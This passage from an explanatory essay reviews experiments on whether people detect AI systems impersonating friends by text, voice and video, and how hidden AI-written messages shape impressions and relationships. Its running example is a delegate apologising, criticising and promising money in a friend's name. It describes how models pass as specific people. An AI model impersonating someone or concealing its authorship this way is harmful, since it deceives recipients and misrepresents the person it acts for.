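|---|---|---|---|
| A real person and a friend imitating them | 30 | The real person, 17 times | 39% to 73% |
| The AI and a friend, both posing as the author | 10 | The AI, 7 times | 40% to 89% |
| The author and the AI | 20 | The author, 13 times | 43% to 82% |

None of these results differs significantly from chance. Interrogators who guessed in every round would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. But friends may still have been able to tell the AI from the author, since the last interval extends to 82%, or about four correct identifications in five. The experiment was too small to establish whether they could.

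The system also imitated only one man, who had helped build it and whose friends were the judges. In the last round he had to answer two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself. His friends had also already seen the AI's messages in the first round. The model was old and no longer available by the time the paper appeared, and Wellyanto and colleagues rightly treat the result as describing only one generation of models.

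Several friends thought the AI overdid the author's habits. One complained about "the overuse of emojis", and another had seen "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third had called the player incompetent and received no comeback, which seemed unlike the author. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. But a friend who finds a message slightly off doesn't necessarily suspect an AI. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been one, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

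*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, gives a clearer answer for the models of its day. The researchers built AI versions of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew them. Each participant had three-minute text chats, sometimes with the person and sometimes with an AI, and then judged which it was. The best AI passed as the person in 44.4% of its chats. The real people passed in 70.5% of theirs and were mistaken for an AI in the rest. By the formula above, that is a *d′* of about 0.68, well above the 0.12 for strangers in Yan's groups. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and Shi's participants knew what the study was about.

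The most successful impostor in this experiment was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on the impersonated person's messages and connected to a searchable memory of that person's life. Larger models that received only sample messages and the memory did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25% of the time and GPT-4o 5.4%, and they failed mostly because they sounded too polished and enthusiastic. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better impostor. However, the extra training cost less than five dollars in computing, and a developer could apply it to newer models too.

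*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared acquaintances with strangers, which Shi and colleagues did not do. One volunteer supplied ten years of private messages, and the researchers used several methods to make a small language model answer 60 questions as that person would. Judges then ranked the AI replies and the volunteer's real reply, mixed together, by how likely the volunteer was to have written each one. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any AI's. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred some of the AI replies to the real one.

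This is good evidence that knowing someone helps, though it comes from one volunteer and twelve judges. The friends could also compare a real reply with the imitations side by side, an advantage Ben lacks because he sees only one message, under Ana's name.

Emotional closeness to the person may matter less than practice with texting them and with AI. Shi and colleagues found that people who often texted with the person detected the AI more reliably, as did people with more experience of AI. Siblings and close friends who rarely texted struggled. A sister who talks to Ana every week but never texts her may therefore be easier to fool by text than a colleague who messages her daily. In the Personal Imitation Game, closeness did not clearly predict success. Of the three closest all-human groups, one got every round wrong and two got every round right. A close friend knows more about the target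 but is also better at impersonating them.

In Shi's experiment, asking about a recent event or the person's surroundings consistently exposed the AI, no matter who asked, because the models had no current information. Asking "Are you AI?" did not, because the models stayed in character. Questions about recent events and surroundings are probably becoming less effective, since a delegate with web access and permission to read Ana's calendar can say what happened last night and where she is. It can also answer the question about the birthday present if she and Ben ever mentioned it in a message.

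### Voice and video

A cloned voice can pass as human without passing as a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested listeners' ability to judge identity and to detect AI separately, using clones of 220 ordinary speakers. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI to them. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. A second group of 300, asked to tell real voices from AI ones, correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) concludes that a voice can sound convincingly like someone without having come from them.

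Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of voice clips sounded like the same person. The speakers were public figures, but listeners mostly failed to recognise them. A clone and a real recording of the same speaker sounded like one person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real recordings from different occasions and 91% for two clips from the same recording. The clones' 59% is well below Barrington's 80%, but it is only ten points below the rate for real recordings from different occasions, because people sound different from one interview to the next.

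Listeners also seem to be losing trust in real speech while detecting fakes about as well as before. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reaches this conclusion by comparing 1,768 players of an online listening game with players of a 2021 version. Accuracy on fake voices changed little, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

This reading probably overstates the players' ability. If they had only become more willing to call a voice fake, they would have caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. Their *d′* fell from about 1.21 to 0.92, which suggests that the fakes became harder to detect and that the players' growing suspicion hid part of the change. The players and recordings differed between the two years, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Fakes from commercial services, which anyone can buy, were the hardest to detect,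 and players caught 61.3% of them.

All of this concerns voices that listeners didn't know well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people have robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers might not fool them. The evidence on familiar voices is thin and mixed:

- In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own and a friend's voice as equally or less trustworthy than recordings, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. This measured impressions, and nobody had to spot a clone.
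- *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with the cloned voice of a professor whom the participants knew. They recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases.
- *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested seven pairs of relatives or friends. A familiar cloned voice that called from a trusted number was highly persuasive.

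The last of these experiments is the smallest but the most realistic. People rarely identify a caller by voice alone, and a name on the screen can lead them to hear the voice they expect.

People appear to have trouble detecting AI even when they can see a face. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 viewers correctly identified 72% of deepfakes, or AI-manipulated videos, and 79% of real videos. They were just as confident about the deepfakes despite their lower accuracy. Viewers in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) accepted more than a quarter of the fakes as real, and their brain activity and eye movements did not differ between fake and real videos. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, by contrast, listeners' brains responded differently to AI and human voices after brief training. Their answers did not improve, however, so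 they failed to use the information available to them, as people did in Yan's chats.

### When nobody has given a warning

Many of these participants were looking for a fake. As is typical, participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) knew from the instructions that some of the videos might be fake, and they had to judge each one. Ben receives his messages without any such instructions.

In truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, people believe what others tell them until something makes them suspicious. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from third parties as examples of such triggers. Yan and colleagues apply the idea to identity, arguing that people assume a fluent chat partner is human until something makes them doubt it.

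This habit is sensible as long as impersonation is rare. Suppose an AI delegate wrote 10 of the next 1,000 messages Ben receives from friends, and he judged all 1,000 as accurately as Shi's participants did. He would catch five or six of the AI's messages, but he would also wrongly accuse his friends of using AI about 290 times, so fewer than one accusation in fifty would be right. That many false accusations would damage his friendships, so Ben is better off trusting his messages, even though Ana's delegate could then deceive him.

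Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied people who had no reason to expect an AI. For a week, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. They came to trust the AI more than the human and complied with its requests more often (46% against 18%). Both partners were strangers, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would notice an AI impersonating a friend.

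In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), viewers who received a warning about deepfakes and their typical flaws detected them no better than viewers who did not, though they seemed more confident. Both groups had to judge whether videos were real, so even viewers without the warning had a reason to be suspicious. The experiment suggests that advice on what to look for adds little for people who are already looking. It doesn't show how viewers would have done if nobody had raised the question, so people may still need a prompt to become suspicious.

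Wellyanto and colleagues infer that an AI that goes undetected in their game would pass more easily in ordinary life, where people pay less attention and assume that their friends are who they seem to be. That is plausible, but the game also made detection harder by lasting only ten minutes, discouraging personal questions and keeping the friends apart. Ordinary friendships go on for years, and friends meet, phone each other and refer back to earlier messages, so a delegate that passes for one evening could still be detected over several months.

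None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a delegate writes to them in place of a real friend. Ana's delegate would give Ben little reason for suspicion, because it writes from her account and knows what they have discussed. The most likely giveaway is a conversation with Ana herself, for example if Ben thanks her for the loan and she doesn't know what he means.

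## How the AI's words become an impression of the person

Ben reads that Ana has felt awful for a week about missing his birthday and concludes that she is kind and that he matters to her. He reads "Start again" and concludes that she is blunt, annoyed or thinks little of his work. People routinely infer a writer's character from a message's wording, tone and apparent effort, and they use these inferences to decide whom to hire, trust or forgive.

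Ben draws conclusions about Ana from the words only because he thinks she wrote them. If she didn't, he can be an excellent judge of people and still form a false impression of her. Researchers can study this by giving people identical words and varying only what they know about the source. If readers who don't know an AI was involved judge the sender just as they would judge a human author, the impression has transferred in full.

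### One message, four accounts of who wrote it

Zhu and Molnar (2025, *Blissful (A)Ignorance*) asked 647 American adults in November 2024 to imagine getting an e-mail from someone called Alex. Depending on the version, Alex was a close friend thanking them for help with a broken leg, a stranger applying to be the family's nanny, a job applicant sending a cover letter, or a colleague commenting on a marketing proposal. ChatGPT wrote all four e-mails, each a little over 200 words long. Neither the recruitment notice nor the instructions mentioned AI.

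Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, which were told different things about the e-mail's origin after reading it. The first group was told that Alex had written every word. The second was told that Alex had generated the whole text with a chatbot and changed nothing. The third was told that either might be true and that they couldn't know which. The fourth was told nothing about the origin, as is usual with e-mail.

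Everyone then rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, such as friendly, sincere, trustworthy, intelligent and thoughtful. Zhu and Molnar standardised the ratings so that 0 is the average for that e-mail across all participants and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. They then averaged them across the ten traits.

| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
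|---|---|
| Alex wrote the e-mail | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the text judged Alex as favourably as people who were assured that Alex wrote every word; the difference of 0.04 is well within chance. The first group gave Alex full credit for gratitude, enthusiasm and professional judgement that ChatGPT had put into words.

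The difference between the first and last rows, 1.33, is the disclosure penalty, or the drop in how a person is judged when the recipient learns that an AI wrote the message. It equals 1.69 within-group standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. If we picked one participant at random from each of these two groups, the one who believed Alex had written the e-mail would have the higher opinion of Alex nearly nine times out of ten. People who thought Alex was the author described someone kind and appreciative, while one participant who knew about the chatbot wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere."

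Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also report an "AI penalty", both for messages that an AI wrote entirely and for messages it only helped write.

People who discover an AI's involvement in a message have usually already formed an opinion of the sender. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, reproduced that sequence with 261 people in Japan. Participants read a text and rated its author. They were then told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of it, from 0 to 100, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. In fact, AI had written every text in full. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, and they fell most for social and interpersonal writing, such as a letter of thanks or a note to a friend in hospital. Readers who knew more about AI were more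 tolerant. Because participants answered the same questions before and after being told about the AI, they may have guessed that their ratings were expected to change, so the direction of the shift is more reliable than its size.

### How much suspicion a reader applies

Zhu and Molnar treat an impression formed in doubt as a weighted average of the two impressions a reader would form if certain:

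*I*(U) = *p*(H) × *I*(H) + *p*(AI) × *I*(AI).

*I*(U) is the impression under uncertainty, *I*(H) the impression of someone known to have written the message, and *I*(AI) the impression of someone known to have generated it. *p*(H) and *p*(AI) are the probabilities that the reader gives to each possibility, and they add up to 1. Since the experiment measured all three impressions, one can work backwards to the reader's suspicion:

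*p*(AI) = (*I*(U) − *I*(H)) / (*I*(AI) − *I*(H)) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.195.

With unrounded averages the answer is 19.4%. Participants judged Alex as if there were about a one in five chance that a chatbot had written the e-mail, even after reading an explanation of chatbots and a reminder that one might have written it. The figure was 18.4% for the friend's thanks and 23.8% for the would-be nanny. Surprisingly, it was lowest for the cover letter, at 14.3%.

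The same formula gives a benchmark for people who were told nothing about the e-mail's origin. A hypothetical reader who allowed for a 10% chance that AI wrote it would have scored Alex at 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × (−0.94), or about 0.26. One who allowed for a 30% chance would have scored Alex at about −0.01. The real participants gave Alex 0.43, as if they had not considered the possibility.

The participants probably hadn't considered that AI might have written the message, although they knew that people use it this way. About 46% of them had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 42% of Americans had done so at some point. The research that Setionago reported found that people expect others to use AI for communication more than they would themselves. People seem to believe this about the public but forget it when they open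 a particular email. Molnar had found the same pattern in May 2021, in a study of how Americans judged people who dined indoors or visited crowded bars. Participants ignored the chance that such a person was unvaccinated against COVID-19 until the researchers mentioned it.

Participants were even more trusting of people they knew, guessing that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used a chatbot for a message. Zhu and Molnar suggest that people may prefer to believe this because it is unpleasant to think that a program produced a friend's kind words.

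Zhu and Molnar call the uninformed impressions "overly positive". That is true of their e-mails, since ChatGPT wrote them all, but it is less obviously true of ordinary correspondence. The 46% is a share of people, not messages, and may include people who used a chatbot for only one message in a fortnight. It also includes people who only had a chatbot edit their text, while the penalty of 1.33 applies to a sender who changed nothing. If one message in twenty came entirely from a chatbot, a perfectly calibrated reader would score an unknown sender at about 0.32, not far below full trust. The experiment could hardly have detected such slight caution, because its results are consistent, within the margin of error, with readers assuming up to about a 6% chance that a chatbot wrote the message.

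Giving full credit may therefore be a reasonable habit that occasionally goes badly wrong, like assuming that a chat partner is human. The weighted average is also an assumption. Wrongly accusing a friend of using AI could do more harm than being fooled, so some participants may have suspected Alex and decided not to hold it against them. In that case, the 19.4% understates what they believed.

### What readers think the words cost

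The 2026 journal version of Zhu and Molnar's paper added a second experiment, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*. Seven months after the first experiment, 654 other Americans read material closer to daily life, including text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner, a post about a summer internship and a dating profile. As in the first experiment, people who knew about the chatbot judged the sender harshly, while those who didn't know judged the sender as they would a human author.

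This time the researchers also asked how much time and mental effort the sender had spent, and how accurately the text reflected the sender's true feelings. Participants who knew that a chatbot had written the text gave lower ratings on all three. Those who knew nothing about how it was written assumed as much mental effort as those who were told the sender wrote it. Perceived mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

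This fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's argument that a sincere apology has to show both effort and understanding. According to *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and well-being, people likewise seem to mind the outsourcing of personal effort more than the AI itself. The statistical step is weaker than the rest of the experiment, however, because the same participants rated the effort and the sender in one sitting. Someone who already disliked the sender might have rated both lower.

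People who often used AI were no more likely than others to suspect that a message was AI-written. Molnar told Dolan that this was the biggest surprise, because he and Zhu had expected people who often send AI-written messages to suspect others of doing the same. In an article for The Conversation, he added that people who use generative AI at least every other day were slightly less harsh than other people on someone they knew had used AI.

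### Credit in live conversation

Receiving an e-mail from a friend is very different from imagining one, and a conversation leaves more room for doubt than a single text. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested real exchanges. They paired 438 online workers to discuss by text how their platform should treat unfairly rejected work. They randomly assigned who could use smart replies from a Google system, whose suggestions tend to be cheerful. Participants could not see whether their partner had smart replies or which messages were suggested by the system. Those with access used smart replies for about one message in seven.

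Because access was random and hidden, the researchers could estimate how using the suggestions affected a partner's impression of the user. The more of a person's messages were smart replies, the higher their partner rated them for cooperation and for affiliation, a measure based on adjectives such as "kindhearted". The estimates have wide margins of error, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but people in actual conversation credited their partners with the pleasantness of words that software had written.

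By contrast, the more a participant *believed* that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they thought the partner was. Suspected use correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some people were suspected and rated poorly without having used smart replies. Unlike the effect of actual use, the link between suspicion and poor ratings is only a correlation, and participants may have suspected partners they already disliked.

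Smart replies are approved messages in miniature, and a delegate that composes whole paragraphs about someone's feelings gives the recipient far more to misattribute.

### When a message counts as evidence of character

A detailed apology seems to be better evidence of its writer's character than "The meeting is at three," which anybody could write. Psychologists call the strength of this evidence diagnosticity. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) used the concept to ask why people think less of a sender who had AI help. People might take the help as a sign that the sender is cold. Or they might just treat the message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, in which case a nasty message should also count less against a sender who had help.

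In their first experiment, 119 Americans imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. In one version John's suggestions had spoiled the participant's plan, and he apologised ("I guess I messed up"). In the other, the participant's suggestions had spoiled John's plan, and he blamed them for it. GPT-4 had written both messages. Half the participants saw a label underneath: "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". On a scale from 1 to 9, they then rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John had, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. From these ratings the researchers calculated a signal-validity score:

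*V* = *w* / (*w* + *c*),

where *w* is the rating for a warm person and *c* the rating for a cold one. A participant who answers 8 and 2 gives the message a score of 0.8, so it points strongly to warmth. At 0.5 the message doesn't help to tell warm people from cold ones, and below 0.5 it points to coldness.

A second experiment, with 280 people, added a message of thanks and a boastful one. Participants rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7.

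| John's message | Signal validity, no label | Signal validity, AI label | Warmth, no label | Warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | not measured | not measured | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Bragging | not measured | not measured | 4.08 | 4.31 |

People took the apology as good evidence of John's warmth only when it wasn't labelled as AI-written. With the label, his warmth rating fell by 1.08 points for the apology and 0.83 for the thanks, and both drops are far too large to be chance. As in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, the unlabelled condition shows impression transfer, because people thought better of John for an "I'm really sorry" that GPT-4 wrote.

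The results for unpleasant messages are much weaker. Labels moved the averages for blame and bragging in the direction Khadpe and colleagues predicted, but none of those differences was statistically significant. They write in their abstract that labels weaken impressions of both warmth and coldness, which is more than the data support. Reliably detecting differences in warmth this small would take roughly 400 people per group, and the second experiment had about 35.

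The evidence that recipients attribute the AI's warmth to the person is therefore stronger than the evidence that they attribute its coldness. Participants do seem to have held the blame against John when the AI wasn't disclosed, since the score of 0.39 is clearly below 0.5. But they thought hardly any better of him when they knew about the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding it made him look worse. Contrarian agents in Yan and colleagues' group chats earned less trust than supportive ones, which is some evidence that coldness transfers too, though the agents impersonated nobody in particular. In a second experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, conversations turned more negative among pairs who received only negative smart replies, such as "I don't get it", but the researchers measured only the language and not what partners thought of each other.

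AI help can also lower people's opinion of the sender's skill, as well as weakening the message as evidence about him. Labels lowered John's rated competence from 4.70 to 4.09 on average, with no clear difference between kinds of message. When participants explained why he had used AI, they doubted his skill more than his regard for other people. About half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 reflected badly on his regard for others.

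Readers judged Alex more harshly than John, using words such as "lazy" and "insincere". This is probably because John had help with parts of a short text, while Alex had the AI write a whole e-mail and changed nothing. A reader can assume that someone who needed help with the wording still had the feeling. If the sender contributed nothing to the text, the decision to delegate it itself reflects badly on the sender.

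### Who takes the blame

An AI known to be involved can also be useful to the person it writes for. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2019), 113 students texted a partner they believed was another participant. After some small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which of nine people should get the five seats in a lifeboat. The partner was working for the researchers and either went along with the student or blocked every agreement with lines such as "That is wrong." Some pairs used WhatsApp, while others used Allo, a now-discontinued Google app that offered smart replies.

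Students then divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome. When the conversation had failed, they gave the partner 83.5% on WhatsApp but only 64.0% on Allo, where they could also blame the AI. They also trusted the Allo partner more. When the conversation had succeeded, they gave the partner about 48% on both apps and gave the AI almost no credit.

The partner had typed every obstructive word and had never sent one of the app's suggestions. Students knew only that AI was present in the conversation, and that was enough for them to judge the partner less harshly.

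This finding rests on 24 failed conversations with each app, and part of it may come from the questionnaire. WhatsApp users could divide the blame only between themselves and their partner, while Allo users had a third option, and people may assign some blame to an option just because it is offered. The finding also seems to conflict with the experiment with John, where the AI label did not noticeably soften the view of him when he blamed his friend. But the questions differed, and people can hold someone less responsible for a failed conversation without thinking them any warmer.

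Hohenstein and Jung use the term "moral crumple zone" for a machine that absorbs blame for a human. They borrowed it from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined it for nearly the reverse situation. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In Elish's examples, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, human operators absorb the blame for a complex system that they only partly controlled.

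When the delegate is hidden, Elish's original arrangement applies again. All Ben's resentment at "Start again" falls on Ana, who had no chance to stop the message. If he had known that a delegate was writing, he might have blamed the rudeness on a clumsy program. He would also have given Ana less credit for the apology. Because he doesn't know, he attributes both the delegate's best and worst sentences to Ana, who doesn't know which it has been sending.

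### What Ben concludes about Ana

The best-supported prediction is that Ben will probably take Ana's apology to be sincere, assume that she spent time and thought on it, and think better of her for it. The closest test is Alex's e-mail thanking a close friend, which was just as effusive and was accepted by readers just as readily.

His assumption about effort may also make the criticism hurt more. If he believes Ana spent an evening with his business plan, he will take "The numbers don't add up" as a considered verdict from someone who knows him. He could shrug off the same comment from a friend who had only glanced at the first page. There is less evidence on whether he will also think her cold. Blunt advice is different from blaming or bragging, and none of these researchers tested a message with an apology followed by hurtful criticism.

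They didn't test promises either. Alex's e-mail to the friend, which ChatGPT wrote, included one ("I promise I'll be there for you"). Participants rated how trustworthy Alex seemed, but weren't asked whether they expected Alex to keep the promise. Ben will probably expect his 500 euros, because he has no reason to think that anyone but Ana offered them.

Ben has also known Ana for years, whereas participants met Alex and John for a few minutes. The signal-validity scores can illustrate the difference this makes if we pretend that the ratings behind them are probabilities. A score of 0.75 then means that a warm person is three times as likely as a cold one to send such an apology. A stranger who was undecided about the sender would become 75% sure that she is warm. If Ben was already 90% sure of Ana, the apology would make him 96% sure. A message like John's, with a score of 0.39, would instead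 lower his 90% to about 85%. By this reckoning, one message does little to change how someone sees an old friend.

But Ben already knows what Ana is like in general. He wants to know whether she is sorry she forgot his birthday and whether she thinks his plan is any good. Years of friendship help him much less with that, and the message may be nearly all the evidence he has. A delegate that keeps up with friends will also keep sending messages, whereas most of these experiments used a single message and the live chats ended within minutes. They can't show whether small false impressions add up over months or whether Ben's other dealings with Ana correct them.

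In all of these experiments, the supposed sender had at least decided to send the message. Alex asked a chatbot for an e-mail and passed it on, John had help with parts of a text, and the online workers tapped the replies they wanted. None of the experiments tested an autonomous delegate. If Ben found out about Ana's delegate, he would learn that the apology wasn't evidence of remorse, nor the insult evidence of contempt. He could then reasonably forgive her the insult, but he might find it harder to forgive her for leaving a program to answer him. The penalty that Zhu and Molnar measured for Alex gives only a rough idea of how much that would lower Ben's opinion of her.

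## Damage to relationships

If Ben never learns about the delegate, he will go on treating Ana as someone who has apologised to him. If he does learn, he will have to decide whether the apology still counts and how he feels about a friend who let software answer him. People who have never used a delegate can also be harmed, once their friends start to wonder who writes their messages. Experiments give some support to the claim that discovery and suspicion damage relationships, though they mostly involved strangers or imagined situations. The claim that impersonation does harm even while it stays hidden rests on reasoning, and the closest measurements suggest that hidden AI help makes people like each other more.

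### While Ben still believes it

People forgive after an apology partly because they take it as a sign that the other person values the relationship. Forster, Billingsley and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value*, tested this explanation by randomly varying whether participants received an apology and whether they had reason to think the relationship valuable. If apologies work by showing that a relationship matters, other evidence of its value should have some of the same effect. The results supported this explanation.

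On this account, Ben forgives Ana because he thinks he has learned how much their friendship means to her. It may mean a great deal, but she doesn't know that an AI apologised in her name or that Ben forgave her. She will therefore act as if none of this happened, and might joke about his age the next time they meet without mentioning the birthday she forgot. If she forgets it again next year, Ben will judge her more harshly than two lapses of memory deserve, because he will believe she did so even after feeling awful about it for a week.

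Ben's reply can cause trouble as well. Suppose he writes that he spent his birthday alone because his marriage is ending, and the delegate answers with something kind. Ben now believes that Ana knows. When she cheerfully asks after his wife a month later, he will think she doesn't care, and she won't understand why he has gone quiet. A daily summary from the delegate would prevent this if Ana read it.

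Ben may also abandon his business plan because he believes that Ana, a friend who knows him well, thinks the numbers don't add up. The software impersonating her could be right, and it could even be better with spreadsheets than she is. But if Ben knew the judgment came from a program, he would probably check his figures or ask somebody else before giving up.

These are conjectures about an invented friendship, and they depend on Ana not finding out. If she really is sorry and reads Ben's replies, he loses much less.

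Some people regard the same kind of concealment as considerate. In *Beyond Authenticity*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a talking avatar with the face and voice of the paper's lead author. Five researchers who had lived far from their families each talked to it and imagined a similar avatar standing in for them at home. One wanted it to "report good news and hide bad news" so that their parents wouldn't worry. In some cases, participants considered not telling relatives that the avatar was an AI if knowing might make the relatives anxious. Li and colleagues connect this to "benevolent deception", the idea that withholding information can be a form of care.

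Adult children already hide bad news from their parents, but on the phone a mother and son can each hear when the other is exhausted. If a cheerful AI avatar calls in the son's place, neither can hear this. Parents who would have sent money or booked a flight won't do so if the avatar reports that everything is fine.

The participants were comfortable leaving routine chat to the avatar but hesitated to let it handle conflicts and serious family matters. They thought people would still hold the represented person accountable for what the avatar said, and one complained that it was "saying things I wouldn't say". The participants were five researchers imagining their own families. Their views can explain why someone might hide the use of an avatar, but the study did not include their parents, who would have to live with the arrangement.

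To measure this harm directly, researchers would have to give some people hidden AI delegates, follow their friendships for months and record what their friends came to rely on. They would also have to deceive participants about their own friends, which an ethics committee might well refuse to approve. The closest substitutes are social media data and short experiments with hidden AI help, and both show people responding well to AI help.

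### Hidden help that people liked

In the smart-reply experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, people rated their partners as friendlier and more cooperative the more those partners used hidden suggestions. A plain comparison of heavy and light users would have been misleading, because friendly people may simply choose more cheerful replies. The researchers avoided this problem with a method called instrumental variables, which uses only the differences that random assignment created. In its simplest form,

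effect = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀),

where *R*₁ is the average rating of partners who had access to smart replies and *R*₀ that of partners who didn't. *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the shares of those partners' messages that were smart replies. Because access was random and hidden, a systematic difference in ratings should come from the replies themselves.

The estimated effect on cooperation, extrapolated to a partner who sent only smart replies, was 15.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 29. The benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

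When one person used more smart replies, the other person's messages also became more positive, even when the researchers excluded any smart replies among them. The statistical evidence is modest, but it suggests how a hidden AI could help a friendship. Ben might answer a warm apology with a warm message of his own, and Ana might feel closer to him if she read it.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about a delegate that does all the writing. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had mostly clicked on suggestions, because they judged that these pairs hadn't had a meaningful conversation. The exclusion was sensible in a study of people using smart replies, but those pairs came closest to leaving the conversation to software. The remaining participants were strangers who talked about workplace policy for around seven minutes, so nobody had time to rely on a false impression.

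The benefit also depends on what the software suggests. Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*, quotes one of the researchers, Malte Jung, who concluded that whoever controls the smart replies has some control over people's interactions. A company could tune a delegate to keep its users' friends writing back, which isn't always best for the friendship.

AI can also help people respond to someone in distress. *Human 2.0?* describes a trial in which AI suggestions increased the empathy people expressed in their messages. Recipients may benefit by feeling better heard than they would after the writer's own clumsy attempt. Ben may have felt better after the delegate's apology than after any that Ana would have managed. But the trial's result concerns what people wrote, and a more empathetic message doesn't guarantee that its reader feels heard. The people in the trial were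 also using the suggestions to answer somebody themselves, whereas Ben's feeling of being heard includes the false belief that Ana listened.

*When Influencers Delegate Replies* studies much more natural behaviour. A large social media platform introduced an AI agent that could answer comments on an influencer's behalf. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare users who had received such a reply with users who hadn't. For example, with invented numbers, the first group might go from 2 comments a month to 3 while the second goes from 2 to 2.4. The first group would probably have increased by 0.4 anyway, so the estimated effect of the AI's reply is the remaining 0.6.

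Users who received an AI reply later commented more on the influencer's posts. The increase was larger when the reply was prompt, relevant and in the influencer's style. It was also larger among loyal followers and when the influencer had rarely answered anyone before. Recipients also shared more posts, and influencers posted more often once they had the AI agent.

The study's implications for hidden delegates depend on whether followers knew that an AI was answering, which is unclear from the abstract. If they knew, the study supports openness, because people willingly engaged with a declared stand-in. If they didn't, the most loyal followers responded most strongly to attention that the influencer never gave them. The larger effect for influencers who rarely reply would fit with followers not knowing, since a rare reply looks like a special favour, but the novelty of getting any reply could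 also explain it.

Extra comments benefit the platform and the influencer, but they don't measure whether followers were better off. Even a clear benefit to followers would be weak evidence that Ana's delegate is good for Ben, because he expects Ana to know him personally, and followers can't reasonably expect that of a celebrity.

### When the secret comes out

Discovering that AI was involved should hurt most when the message was an apology, because an apology means little unless it comes from the person who owes it. In *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, Glikson and Asscher (2023) studied the use of AI for apologies in three imagined conflicts between colleagues in multinational workplaces, where people may have good reason to want help with language. They expected that knowing about the AI could make an apology seem less authentic.

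*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 464 people to apologies that either were warm or emphasised competence, and that were attributed to either a human or an AI. People found an apology less sincere and had more negative feelings about it when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a human had. These reactions affected trust and forgiveness, to a degree that depended on the apology's tone. Warmth improved the apologies attributed to a human.

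The experiment concerned crisis communication, in which the apology typically comes from an organisation. Few people expect a company's press office to feel personally sorry, so learning that software wrote its statement may disappoint them less. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones. That gives some reason to expect a stronger reaction between friends. *The illusion of empathy* adds that people particularly expect authenticity during health crises and major life events, and that they can quickly stop believing an AI is authentic.

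Ben would also learn about the AI much later than the participants in these experiments did. They knew who the supposed author was when they judged the apology, whereas he has already forgiven Ana and may have spent several pleasant months with her since. He might still forgive her, because he is no longer angry about the birthday, or he might withdraw his forgiveness and resent the deception as well. In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, readers generally thought less of an author after learning about the AI, but they had not already forgiven that author for something, as Ben has.

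Ana's best defence is that she didn't know about the message. This clears her of lying to Ben about her feelings, but it also means she has never apologised for missing his birthday.

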